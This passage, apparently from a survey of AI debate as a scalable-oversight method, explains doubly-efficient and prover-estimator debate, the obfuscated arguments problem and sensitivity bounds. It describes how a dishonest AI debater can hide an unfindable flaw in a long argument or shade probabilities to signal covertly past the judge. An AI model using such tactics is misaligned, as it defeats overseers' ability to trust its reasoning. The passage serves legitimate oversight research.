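If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many people that one question. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to her stated probability, and Bob wins otherwise. If Bob never stops, the result of the last step decides the debate.

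Suppose Alice wants to exclude a caffeine study and says three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. The copies supply 0.62 and 0.81, which add up to 1.43. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. If Bob thinks the true share is far from three quarters, he can stop the debate there.

The random numbers deal with a weakness of the halving method, in which Alice could choose events that were each plausible but almost impossible together. If either number is truly random, the remainder of the sum is random too, and neither debater can steer the result. The copies must not communicate, which for a language model only requires asking it the question again without the earlier messages.

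An honest claimant with a true claim wins at least three fifths of the time, and a false claim fails at least three fifths of the time. Repeating the debate improves these odds. If the judge goes with the majority result of 101 debates, the honest side wins about 98 percent of the time.

The guarantee holds only if small errors in the individual steps can't add up to a large error in the result. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* states this as a *Lipschitz condition*. The computation is *K-Lipschitz* if the probability that it ends in "yes" changes by less than Kδ when the probability of "yes" changes by at most δ for any or all of the human answers.

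The paper contrasts taking an average with checking whether a count is odd or even. Suppose a computation asks a hundred people a yes-or-no question and reports the answer of one chosen at random. If the probability of each person's answer is off by one percentage point, the probability of the result is off by at most one point, so K is about 1. Now suppose the computation reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, and everyone's answer is certain. If each person instead has a 1 percent chance of giving the opposite answer, the probability of the right result falls from 100 percent to about 57 percent, so K is at least 43.

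The table compares the resources used by three protocols in the paper, ignoring constant factors. T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question to the oracle.

| Protocol | Each honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving, fixed answers | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination, fixed answers | T log T | l log T | Constant |
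| Cross-examination, random answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Any computation of T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T. But the judge would then need about T² human answers, which is more work than checking every step. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

Even when K is small, the "constant" number of answers the judge needs can be very large. The judge asks for 192d² log 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, this is nearly 20 million answers to a single disputed question. Alice loses the dispute if her probability differs from the judge's estimate by 1/(4d) or more, which is a sixth of a percentage point when K = 1. These figures come from a proof and may leave room for improvement. The researchers also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using different constants. In any version,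 though, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many answers.

The strict margin also requires an honest Alice to predict people's opinions that accurately at every step. The paper acknowledges that this may overestimate AI systems' abilities, and leaves open whether the protocol could work with debaters who have only approximate knowledge of human judgement. It also leaves open what happens when people answer some questions wrongly. The protocol can handle disagreement between people, but if most of them make the same mistake, an honest Alice has to repeat it.

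A looser margin would create a different problem, because Alice could shade her probabilities without losing a dispute. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can use this freedom to convey information unrelated to the question. For example, she might state every probability slightly too high to signal one thing and slightly too low to signal another. Each step reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps, even if the verdict is correct. They propose that Bob also look for persistent bias across a run of recent steps. This limits the signalling but gives the judge more work, and it does not guarantee that the debate conveys nothing unrelated to the question.

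### The cost of writing everything down

Cross-examination saves the judge's time, but Alice still has to write out the whole computation and Bob has to work through it. Their work grows quickly when an argument branches. Suppose a claim rests on q subclaims, each of those rests on q more, and so on for d levels. The bottom level then has q^d claims, and exploring the full tree takes about q^d work, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

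If each claim splits into ten subclaims, six levels give a million claims at the bottom, and Bob needs 20 bits to point to one of them. Twelve levels give a trillion claims, but the pointer grows only to 40 bits. So when the depth doubles, the judge has to read only twice as much, even though the amount of work the debaters have to do is squared.

Doubly-efficient debate therefore covers fewer questions than the original proposal, since it requires a complete written argument of feasible length that a person with enough time could read and check. Counting the primes below 2^400 does not meet this requirement, because Alice could not feasibly work out the counts she has to state. An AI might also reach a conclusion by a feasible computation but have no written justification of feasible length that a person could check.

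Later protocols can avoid exploring the whole tree when a few wrong subclaims would not overturn the conclusion. Otherwise, debaters who cannot do q^d work have to go back to splitting the claim level by level, and Bob has to choose a branch without having checked everything beneath it.

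## What if nobody can find the flaw in a false argument?

Trials with human debaters in 2019 and 2020 showed how a liar can exploit an argument that is too large for Bob to check.

### What happened when people debated

A team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AIs, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The team settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little mathematics but confuse most people. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One expert honestly defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. In the early debates, which had few rules, even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate were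 unreliable.

The dishonest debaters had several ways to avoid defeat. They pretended not to understand an awkward question and replied with a question of their own. They also broke the problem down in a misleading way, so that each claim was true but the claims together pointed to the wrong answer.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg containing trapped air, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if you count only the ice, but not if you count the ice and air together. The liar could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the switch.

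The team responded with new rules, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), list along with the problems they address:

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Evading questions | Debaters state separate claims and objections, and the next round covers only one of them |
| True claims with a misleading implication | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
| Shifting meanings | Cross-examination |
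| Returning to the same question forever | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next topic |
| Overstated probabilities | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities instead of wins |

The last rule is needed because a liar who assigns a probability of 99.99 percent to an event that is 98 percent likely will look like the better forecaster 98 percent of the time.

In the original form of cross-examination, Bob questions copies of Alice saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copies don't know which part of her argument he has since attacked. If their answers differ, he shows the judge the contradiction. If they agree on one meaning, he attacks the step that this meaning makes false. Alice therefore has to settle her whole argument at the start, much as if she had written it out. Because people can't be copied, the researchers proposed that a teammate who has seen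 only the earlier part of the debate answer for a human debater.

The one remaining failure appeared when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Playing the honest side, she was confident that the argument was wrong but could not say where.

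The team had given up statistical comparisons early on so that it could find and fix failures faster. The trials therefore show that this failure occurs, but not how often.

### An error as hard to find as a prime factor

Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Alice splits a false claim into many steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong, and there are too many to search. Bob can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), if he has to pick one, he can do no better than guess at random.

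The clearest example uses prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 221, which is 13 × 17, is prime. A quick test shows that the claim is false without finding either factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if 221 were prime, dividing 2^220 by 221 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 16.

Alice defends her claim anyway. If 221 had factors, one of them would be between 2 and 14, so she makes two subclaims:

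1. No number from 2 to 8 divides 221.
2. No number from 9 to 14 divides 221.

Bob picks one range, Alice splits it in two, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to try. Because 221 is small, Bob can find its factor 13 and always choose the range that contains it. The judge then finds that 13 divides 221 exactly, and Alice loses.

If 221 is replaced with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, both debaters can still run a fast test, such as the Miller–Rabin test, and be confident that the number is not prime. But no known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a number in a feasible time. It takes about a thousand splits to get down to a single number, and Bob has to choose a half at each one. If he had a reliable way to choose correctly, he could use it to find a factor, so refuting Alice is as hard as factoring the number.

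If Bob guesses, his chance of ending at a factor is less than 1 in 10^300. The judge almost certainly tests a number that does not divide RSA-2048, finds that Alice's last claim is true, and declares her the winner. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, because she only has to cut ranges in half.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular argument to make a real debate fail. Bob can offer a short proof that the fast test works, and he may persuade the judge that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in that proof. His failure to find a factor would then be only weak evidence against him.

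The general recipe is harder to counter. Suppose Alice defends a false answer, F. She picks statements A, B and C, each of which seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false. She argues that F follows from "A" and "if A, then F", then supports each of these with two further steps. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false.

| Alice's step | When it is false |
|---|---|
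| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A and B are both false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A and C are both true |
| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one step is false, and each step is equally likely to be the false one. Alice can keep splitting the steps in the same way. After 20 levels, she has about a million steps, and still only one is false.

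The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. Eventually she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make her answer follow. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they were studying.

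### What the original theorem took for granted

The theorem of Irving and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes unlimited computing power, which would let Bob factor RSA-2048 and pick the right half every time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class *MA*. This class is similar to NP, except that the checker may make random choices and has a small chance of error. In practice, such conclusions require a complete written argument, as in doubly-efficient debate.

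*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) shows how much work a hidden flaw can add. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 steps to justify to a person. If Bob can tell which step is wrong, Alice has to justify only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if Alice fills her argument with questions that neither debater can answer, Bob has to check the justification of every step, which takes a million steps.

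Iterated amplification has the same weakness. The person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and may be unable to tell that this has happened without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

### Why the judge can't reject every argument of this kind

A true argument can look the same as a false one whose flaw nobody can find. An expert may rely on concepts and instincts built up over years, and an argument that a layperson could check step by step may be far longer than the expert's own reasoning. Barnes and Christiano drew up such arguments, as trees of claims, for correct answers to the physics questions. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already about 30 claims. At the bottom of the trees, the two sides' probabilities for a claim differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent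 sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

An honest Bob who faces a false argument says that there must be a mistake somewhere but he can't find it. A dishonest Bob can say the same about a true argument. Any step the judge checks will always be correct if the argument is true, and almost always correct if it is false.

A flaw that nobody can find makes it harder to meet the condition under which honesty is Alice's better strategy, (c + p − 1)(w + l) > k_h − k_d. Suppose one claim is wrong among the million at the bottom of a six-level argument with ten subclaims per claim. If Bob guesses, his chance p of catching Alice is one in a million. Her false case takes little effort (k_d is small), because she only has to keep splitting claims. Even if the judge accepts every honest claim (c = 1) and w = l = 1, the left side is 0.000002, so honesty is the better strategy only if an honest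 case takes almost no more effort than a false one. Training on such debates would also be very slow. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that Bob would need about a million debates on average to catch one lie.

The judge could instead reject every argument whose steps Bob cannot assess. That raises p but lowers c by as much. If the judge cannot tell true arguments from false ones, it accepts both kinds equally often, so c = 1 − p and the left side is zero.

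### Would a stronger opponent or a different rule help?

One option is to give Bob more computing power than Alice. A thousand times as much lets him search a thousand times as many steps, but Alice can cancel this out with ten more rounds of halving. *Prover-Estimator Debate* warns that an honest debater might need exponentially more computation than a dishonest one. Extra power may still help in milder cases. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of asking for the best option of some kind, where more searching gradually finds better ones. The judge could then check whether the result depends on which side has more computing power. This doesn't work for factoring, because there is little partial progress to make before finding a factor.

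Penalising long arguments would also hurt honest debaters, sometimes more than dishonest ones. In Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, establishing the truth can take more statements than supporting a lie. One of the honest arguments about icebergs had more than 20 claims before its second branch had reached the bottom. A length limit that excludes obfuscated arguments would exclude this one too, which would lower c.

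Asking copies of Alice where her own argument is weakest would not produce a contradiction, because she doesn't know where the error is and so has nothing to hide. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether she can answer this kind of question. Bob secretly multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If the copy claims that a range contains no factor when Bob knows it contains one, he can prove the copy wrong.

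A commenter objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if Bob's question and the original were known to be about equally hard, and that nobody knew how to state such an assumption usefully. Alice must also be unable to tell Bob's question from a real one, and for some problems Bob can't create a suitable question. For example, the problem might be to find an input that a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data irreversibly, turns into a fixed output. Creating such a problem together with its solution is as hard as solving one.

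Another commenter suggested holding a separate debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. But Bob may be suspicious because he has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy to him, which he can't easily justify to a judge step by step. Nobody had tested this systematically, or checked whether other experts could find the errors in the physics arguments.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how many answers any rule needs from the human-judgement oracle. In the six-level argument above, suppose every claim needs all ten of its subclaims and the questions at the bottom are all different. The judge and an honest Bob together then need at least 800,000 answers to be right at least 90 percent of the time. The proof assumes that they can learn about the steps only by asking the oracle, so a rule that uses other knowledge of how the answers are related might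 need fewer.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would show whether it is false, either because the argument is small or because many errors would be needed to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified with such arguments. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol in which Bob estimates probabilities instead of locating the error, still rejects true arguments that a few small errors could overturn.

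## Which arguments can be checked without finding the flaw first?

A reviewer of long, tangled code may be sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to one, but can still estimate how likely each part is to be wrong. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced *prover-estimator debate*, a protocol that relies on this ability. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims in Alice's argument instead of having to find the error, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

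### Bob gives odds and Alice looks for his mistakes

Li and colleagues give an example that suits this protocol as well as their own. Alice's research relies on a statistical assumption, which everyone agrees to accept if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. In each subclaim, Alice asserts that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

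The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and lists her subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. His estimates can depend on each other, for instance if two papers use the same data.
4. A trusted random draw turns Bob's probabilities into a yes or no for every subclaim, and the agreed rule, here a majority vote, combines them. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
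5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. When the subclaims are simple enough, a person judges the one Alice has picked. Alice gains or loses in proportion to Bob's error, again depending on whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. The stakes grow with each stage because only the last stage uses human judgement.

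Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption and a person can judge each paper directly. The opening reward is worth 1 point, the comparison in step 4 up to 4 points, and the person's verdict up to 16. If both sides are honest, Bob gives the assumption a probability of 100 percent, and Alice earns 1 point. If Bob instead says 20 percent, her opening reward falls to 0.2 points on average. If he then gives honest probabilities for the papers, they produce a majority every time. This contradicts his 20 percent, and Alice collects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points from the comparison.

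To avoid the contradiction, Bob has to make the majority fail in 80 percent of the draws, which requires changing the answer to "no" for at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers in each of those draws. Even if he spreads these errors as evenly as possible, his probability for some paper will be wrong by at least 0.2. Alice picks that paper, the person confirms that it supports the assumption, and she collects at least 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 points. Alice ends with at least 3.4 points, so Bob would have done better to be honest.

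The protocol also handles obfuscated arguments. For example, Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and defends the claim by repeatedly splitting the range of possible factors. Bob runs a fast test and puts the probability that the number is prime near zero, so Alice gains almost nothing from her opening answer. Once neither debater knows which half of the remaining range contains the factor, Bob gives each half an even chance of containing it, and adds that if one half contains no factor, the other must. These estimates are consistent with his first answer. Alice can gain only by predicting which estimate is wrong and in which direction, which requires knowing where the factor is.

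In the general proof, Bob starts out less informed, with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever Alice's strategy would reveal a systematic gap between his probabilities and the truth, the proof corrects his probabilities to close it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the number of corrections is limited, so the resulting Bob needs only limited computation beyond Alice's own. But each correction uses the true answers, which may take exponential work to find, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to construct him.

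### Why honest arguments have to be stable

Suppose instead that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. The claim is still true, but Bob can now lie by misstating each paper's probability only slightly. To lower the probability of a majority to 20 percent, he needs only one supporting paper to fail in 80 percent of the draws. If he chooses that paper at random from the 50 in each draw, his probability for each is wrong by just 0.016. With the same stakes as before, an honest Alice earns about 0.2 points from the opening and 0.26 from the person's verdict. She would have earned 1 point if Bob had been honest, so Bob gains by lying.

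*Stability* rules this out. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims change the claim's probability by at most ρε, however Bob arranges the errors. The first version of the paper required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank as they passed from subclaims to claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in that version's main theorem, and their July 2026 revision uses a definition that allows larger values of ρ. The stakes must then grow by a factor of ρ at each stage, as they did by a factor of 4 in the example. Stakes that grew by a factor of 50 would protect Alice in the 50-paper case too, but her reward for honesty would be 1/2,500 of the final stake, which is a very weak signal for training.

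Alice's argument has to be stable only when her claim is true. If her claim is false, Bob can hold her average reward close to zero even if her argument is unstable and full of questions nobody can answer. If her claim is true but she has no stable argument for it, Bob may be able to beat her, and the system loses a correct answer. Developers could notice this failure because Alice's average reward would fall below a known level. Completeness therefore depends on stability but soundness does not, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is needed for usefulness and not for safety.

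Soundness holds only on average over a range of questions, so training can leave Alice dishonest on a small fraction of them, and the judge can't tell whether a particular question is one of these. Soundness also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first. For every dishonest strategy of hers there is a Bob who defeats it, but a different strategy may need a different Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

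Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post that summarises the paper, Irving says that if Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer through an argument in ways Bob cannot defend against. The main theorem's limit on Bob's work also contains a factor of 2^(2q) for q subclaims, because he may have to represent a probability for every combination of answers. For 99 papers the factor is about 4 × 10^59, so the theorem is informative only when each claim has a few subclaims.

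Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the first attempt to train language models with the full protocol. They used copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as both debaters on questions about long stories, and stronger models in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no clear trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative throughout. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In one transcript the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50 percent.

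Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. Their experiment cannot establish that, because the prover barely changed during training and so never responded to the incentives, while the estimator learned from the stronger models' verdicts on individual subclaims rather than from winning or losing the game. They also treated repeated checks of the final subclaim as a way to satisfy stability, but these checks only make the judge more reliable, not the argument less fragile. They say the debates were too shallow to test whether the protocol resists hidden flaws. The result does show that small models may fail at the first requirement, breaking a claim into relevant parts.

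### Measuring how fragile an argument is

In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice now states an answer to every subclaim, and Bob looks only at how her answers combine, so he doesn't have to estimate anything about the subclaims themselves. If he shows that a few errors could reverse the conclusion too easily, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with it.

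The protocol needs an exact measure of "too easily". Let f be the rule that combines the answers, such as a majority vote, and let z be the list of answers Alice gives. A set B of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims changes the result of f. The *fractional block sensitivity* of f at z is the solution to a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under limits that are also sums. It assigns a weight w_B to each sensitive block:

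**Maximise the sum of all w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.**

If three papers all support a claim and the result is decided by majority vote, reversing any two answers changes the result. Each of the three pairs is therefore a sensitive block, as is the set of all three. Each pair can be given a weight of ½, because each paper belongs to two pairs and the weights of the blocks containing it can total at most 1. The three pairs then have a total weight of 1.5. If blocks could not share papers, only one would fit and the total would be 1. The measure is called fractional because it uses fractional weights to count overlapping blocks.

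The weights also describe the best way for a dishonest Bob to lie in prover-estimator debate. Suppose he reverses the answers in block B with probability εw_B. The limits ensure that his probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most ε, and his probability for the whole claim is then wrong by ε times the total weight. The largest possible total is therefore the smallest ρ for which the step is ρ-stable, so the two papers measure the same property.

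Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same solution value. In this case the dual assigns a weight t_i to each subclaim instead of each block:

**Minimise the sum of all t_i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1.**

A weight of ½ on each of the three papers is enough, since every block contains at least two of them, and the total is again 1.5. No choice of block weights can exceed this total. The sum of w_B·t_i over every block B and every subclaim i in B is at least the sum of the w_B, because the subclaim weights in each block add up to at least 1. The same sum is at most the sum of the t_i, because the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1. So the sum of the w_B is never greater than the sum of the t_i, and if the two are equal, the first is as large as possible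 and the second is as small as possible.

Bob uses the dual solution to choose what to check. He picks subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the t values, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of landing in any given set of errors that could reverse the conclusion. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, note that the measure equals, up to a constant factor, an older one called randomised certificate complexity, which is essentially the number of places a checker has to look, at random, to test whether a written proof is right.

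Alice might say that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption and 33 do not. The claim can then be false only if at least 17 of the 66 answers are wrong, because 66 − 17 = 49 is one short of a majority. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and ignores the rest, so the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.88. He picks one of the 66 at random. If the claim is false, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false answer.

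| Alice's answers | Rule | Errors needed to reverse it | ρ | Bob's chance of picking an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 support | Majority | 17 | 3.88 | At least 26% |
| 50 of 99 support | Majority | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| 99 of 99 are right | All must be right | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

### Why repeated sampling catches a lie

The judge sets in advance a limit ρ on the sensitivity of each step and a depth d, the number of times Alice splits the claim. At every level, Alice's answers to the subclaims must combine to give the answer she is defending, and the step's sensitivity must not exceed ρ. If either check fails, she loses. After d levels, a person answers the one remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

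Li and colleagues prove that Alice loses with probability at least ρ^−d whenever her original answer is false, whatever she does. The proof follows the lie down the levels:

1. Suppose her answer to the current claim is false. If all her answers to the subclaims were true, they would combine to give the true answer. They combine to give her false one, so at least one of them is false.
2. Let B be the set of subclaims she has answered falsely. Reversing exactly those answers gives the true answers and so changes the result. B is therefore a sensitive block.
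3. The dual weights in B add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, Alice is again defending a false answer, and the same argument applies one level down.
5. If this happens d times in a row, which has a probability of at least (1/ρ)^d, the person sees that her last answer is false.

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument stays within the limit. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for her, and following the sampling rule is a dominant strategy for Bob. This holds for every question, not just on average. Bob doesn't need to know what Alice knows, because his strategy doesn't depend on which of her answers are true. For a majority vote, a short program with a random number generator could play his part.

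With ρ = 4 and d = 3, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. If Alice has to win every run, 191 runs catch it at least 95 percent of the time. A person then answers 191 questions, whereas checking the whole argument would take 99³ = 970,299 if each claim has 99 subclaims. Alice also does less work, answering 297 subclaims per run and at most 56,727 in all, although the ones near the top may be hard. More fragile arguments need more runs. The judge needs about 374,000 at ρ = 50 and about 2.9 million at ρ = 99, which is three times the number of questions in the full check.

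In the condition for honesty to be the better strategy, (c + p − 1)(w + l) > k_h − k_d, an honest Alice is never rejected, so c = 1, and a single run gives p = ρ^−d. The condition becomes

**(w + l)/ρ^d > k_h − k_d**

For ρ = 4, d = 3 and w = l = 1, the left side is 2/64, or about 0.03. With one run, honesty is the better strategy only if preparing an honest case costs less than 0.03 more than preparing a false one. With 191 runs, p rises to 0.95 and the left side to 1.9. Raising the penalty l can also make honesty the better strategy, since an honest Alice never pays it. If honest work costs 0.3 more and w = 1, a penalty of just over 18 is enough with a single run.

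This depends heavily on c being exactly 1. If the judge's mistakes make an honest Alice lose 1 in 64 runs, the left side can be zero however large the penalty is. Even if they make her lose only 1 percent of runs, she would win all 191 runs just 15 percent of the time. The judge could allow a few losses, but a careful liar may lose only 1.6 percent of runs, and distinguishing 1.6 percent from 1 percent takes several thousand runs.

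The limit on sensitivity also affects true claims. If ρ may not exceed 4, then 66 is the smallest number of supporting papers that Alice can report out of 99. Suppose the true number is 60. A clear majority still supports the assumption, but an honest Alice loses immediately because her sensitivity is 60/11, or about 5.5. She would do better to report 66 by including six papers that don't support it. Bob picks one of those six only once in 11 runs, and even then she may avoid losing at the lower levels. Honesty is a dominant strategy only for claims with an argument inside the limit. Raising the limit to 5.5 would allow the honest argument, but the judge would need about 500 runs instead of 191.

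The theorem also assumes that a person can easily confirm that the subclaims settle the claim under the agreed rule. Some liars in OpenAI's trials used misleading breakdowns in which every subclaim was true. Sampling can't expose these, so the judge has to reject the breakdown itself.

### A matching limit on every other rule

Li and colleagues also show that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They consider a checker that combines the judge with an honest Bob. It sees Alice's entire argument, can talk to her without limit, and can choose each question to the human-judgement oracle based on earlier answers. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − δ must ask the oracle at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d questions.

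This is because a liar can use the block weights to find a set of errors that gets little attention, much as Bob uses the dual weights to spread his attention over every dangerous set. However the checker divides its questions among the subclaims, some sensitive block gets at most 1/ρ of them. If the liar chooses such a block at each of d levels, the resulting set of errors at the bottom gets at most ρ^−d of the questions. If the checker never asks about that set, it cannot distinguish the false argument from a true one.

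For an argument with three levels and 66 of 99 papers at each step, any checker needs at least 53 answers to reach 95 percent accuracy. The sampling protocol needs 174 runs if the judge uses the exact value of ρ rather than rounding it up to 4. This ratio of roughly three to one stays about the same as arguments get deeper.

The bound includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge asks only one question about this argument when the answers are fixed, but Bob has to predict the answers to all 970,299 questions. A million predictions may be feasible for an AI, so doubly-efficient debate could be better for a moderately sized argument if Bob predicts people well. The sampling protocol is more useful when the argument is too large for Bob to work through, or when he cannot tell which answers are right.

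A six-level argument in which every subclaim matters needs 800,000 answers, which is one case of this bound. The bound holds only if the questions at the bottom are all different and human judgement is an oracle, meaning a black box that a checker can only question. Famous results about proofs by a single claimant rely on the mathematical structure of the computation inside the box. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, since it would be like reading the code behind it. They suggest looking for weaker assumptions about the oracle, or for a way to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

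### Which real arguments are stable?

Conclusions that rest on the weight of evidence are the best candidates for checking without finding the flaw first. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, researchers often drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as an everyday example of testing for stability. They also suggest that Alice could use many tests to defend a program, so that no single test has to be conclusive. This works only if the tests would not all miss the same bug.

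A chain of deductions in which every step matters is not stable. Neither is a contract that one misplaced comma could ruin, nor a claim that a system has no security holes. Regrouping the steps makes no difference. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 1,000 if Alice presents it as a single list. If she arranges it as a three-level tree with ten branches at each node, ρ falls to 10, but ρ^d is still 1,000.

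This is also why limiting ρ is not enough without limiting depth. When Alice splits a range of possible factors in half, both halves must be free of factors, so ρ is only 2. But RSA-2048 takes so many splits that ρ^−d is practically zero. Beth Barnes, whose trials first exposed the problem, argues similarly in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying.

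One proposed remedy is redundancy. *Prover-Estimator Debate* reports a proof that an argument has a stable version if enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgement in it. The judge replaces each judgement with a majority vote, a method John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study checks on a single claimant and similarly suggest rephrasing a question or putting it to several people.

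Voting keeps scattered mistakes, such as a single misjudged paper, from defeating an honest argument, but it makes a liar who can choose where the errors go harder to catch. If an argument has ten necessary steps, each decided by a majority of nine papers, Alice can make one false step look true by lying about only five of the 90 papers. Bob then has a 1 in 18 chance of catching her if he checks one paper at random, compared with 1 in 10 if he checks one step directly.

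The remedy also brings back a safety risk. If the pieces of evidence share a hidden weakness, the majority can be wrong and the judge will accept a false claim. The protocol cannot detect this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say independence has to be established by other means, such as knowing what caused the evidence. People's errors can be linked too. Another commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* imagines judges who always find negative-sounding claims improbable. Alice could exploit this because she writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue. Bob would then have to either disagree with the judge or contradict himself.

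Barnes admires the proof but doesn't think it should do much to change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, since the protocol does not solve the examples that she and Christiano originally gave. One hope she still sees is that the problem is rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build or because debaters usually have a compact, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in the physics trials might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she doubts that a compact, stable argument always exists. For instance, a model that learned to translate without seeing any translations may translate a sentence correctly but have no such argument for its translation.

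She also hopes for a protocol that shows whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even when the full proof is long and every step matters. A judge who could confirm that the debaters had this kind of understanding could also trust some unstable arguments.

Jacob Pfau, another commenter, proposes measuring how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether the proof relies on another specific theorem, before a judge who cannot see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

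## Can a single AI be checked without an opponent?

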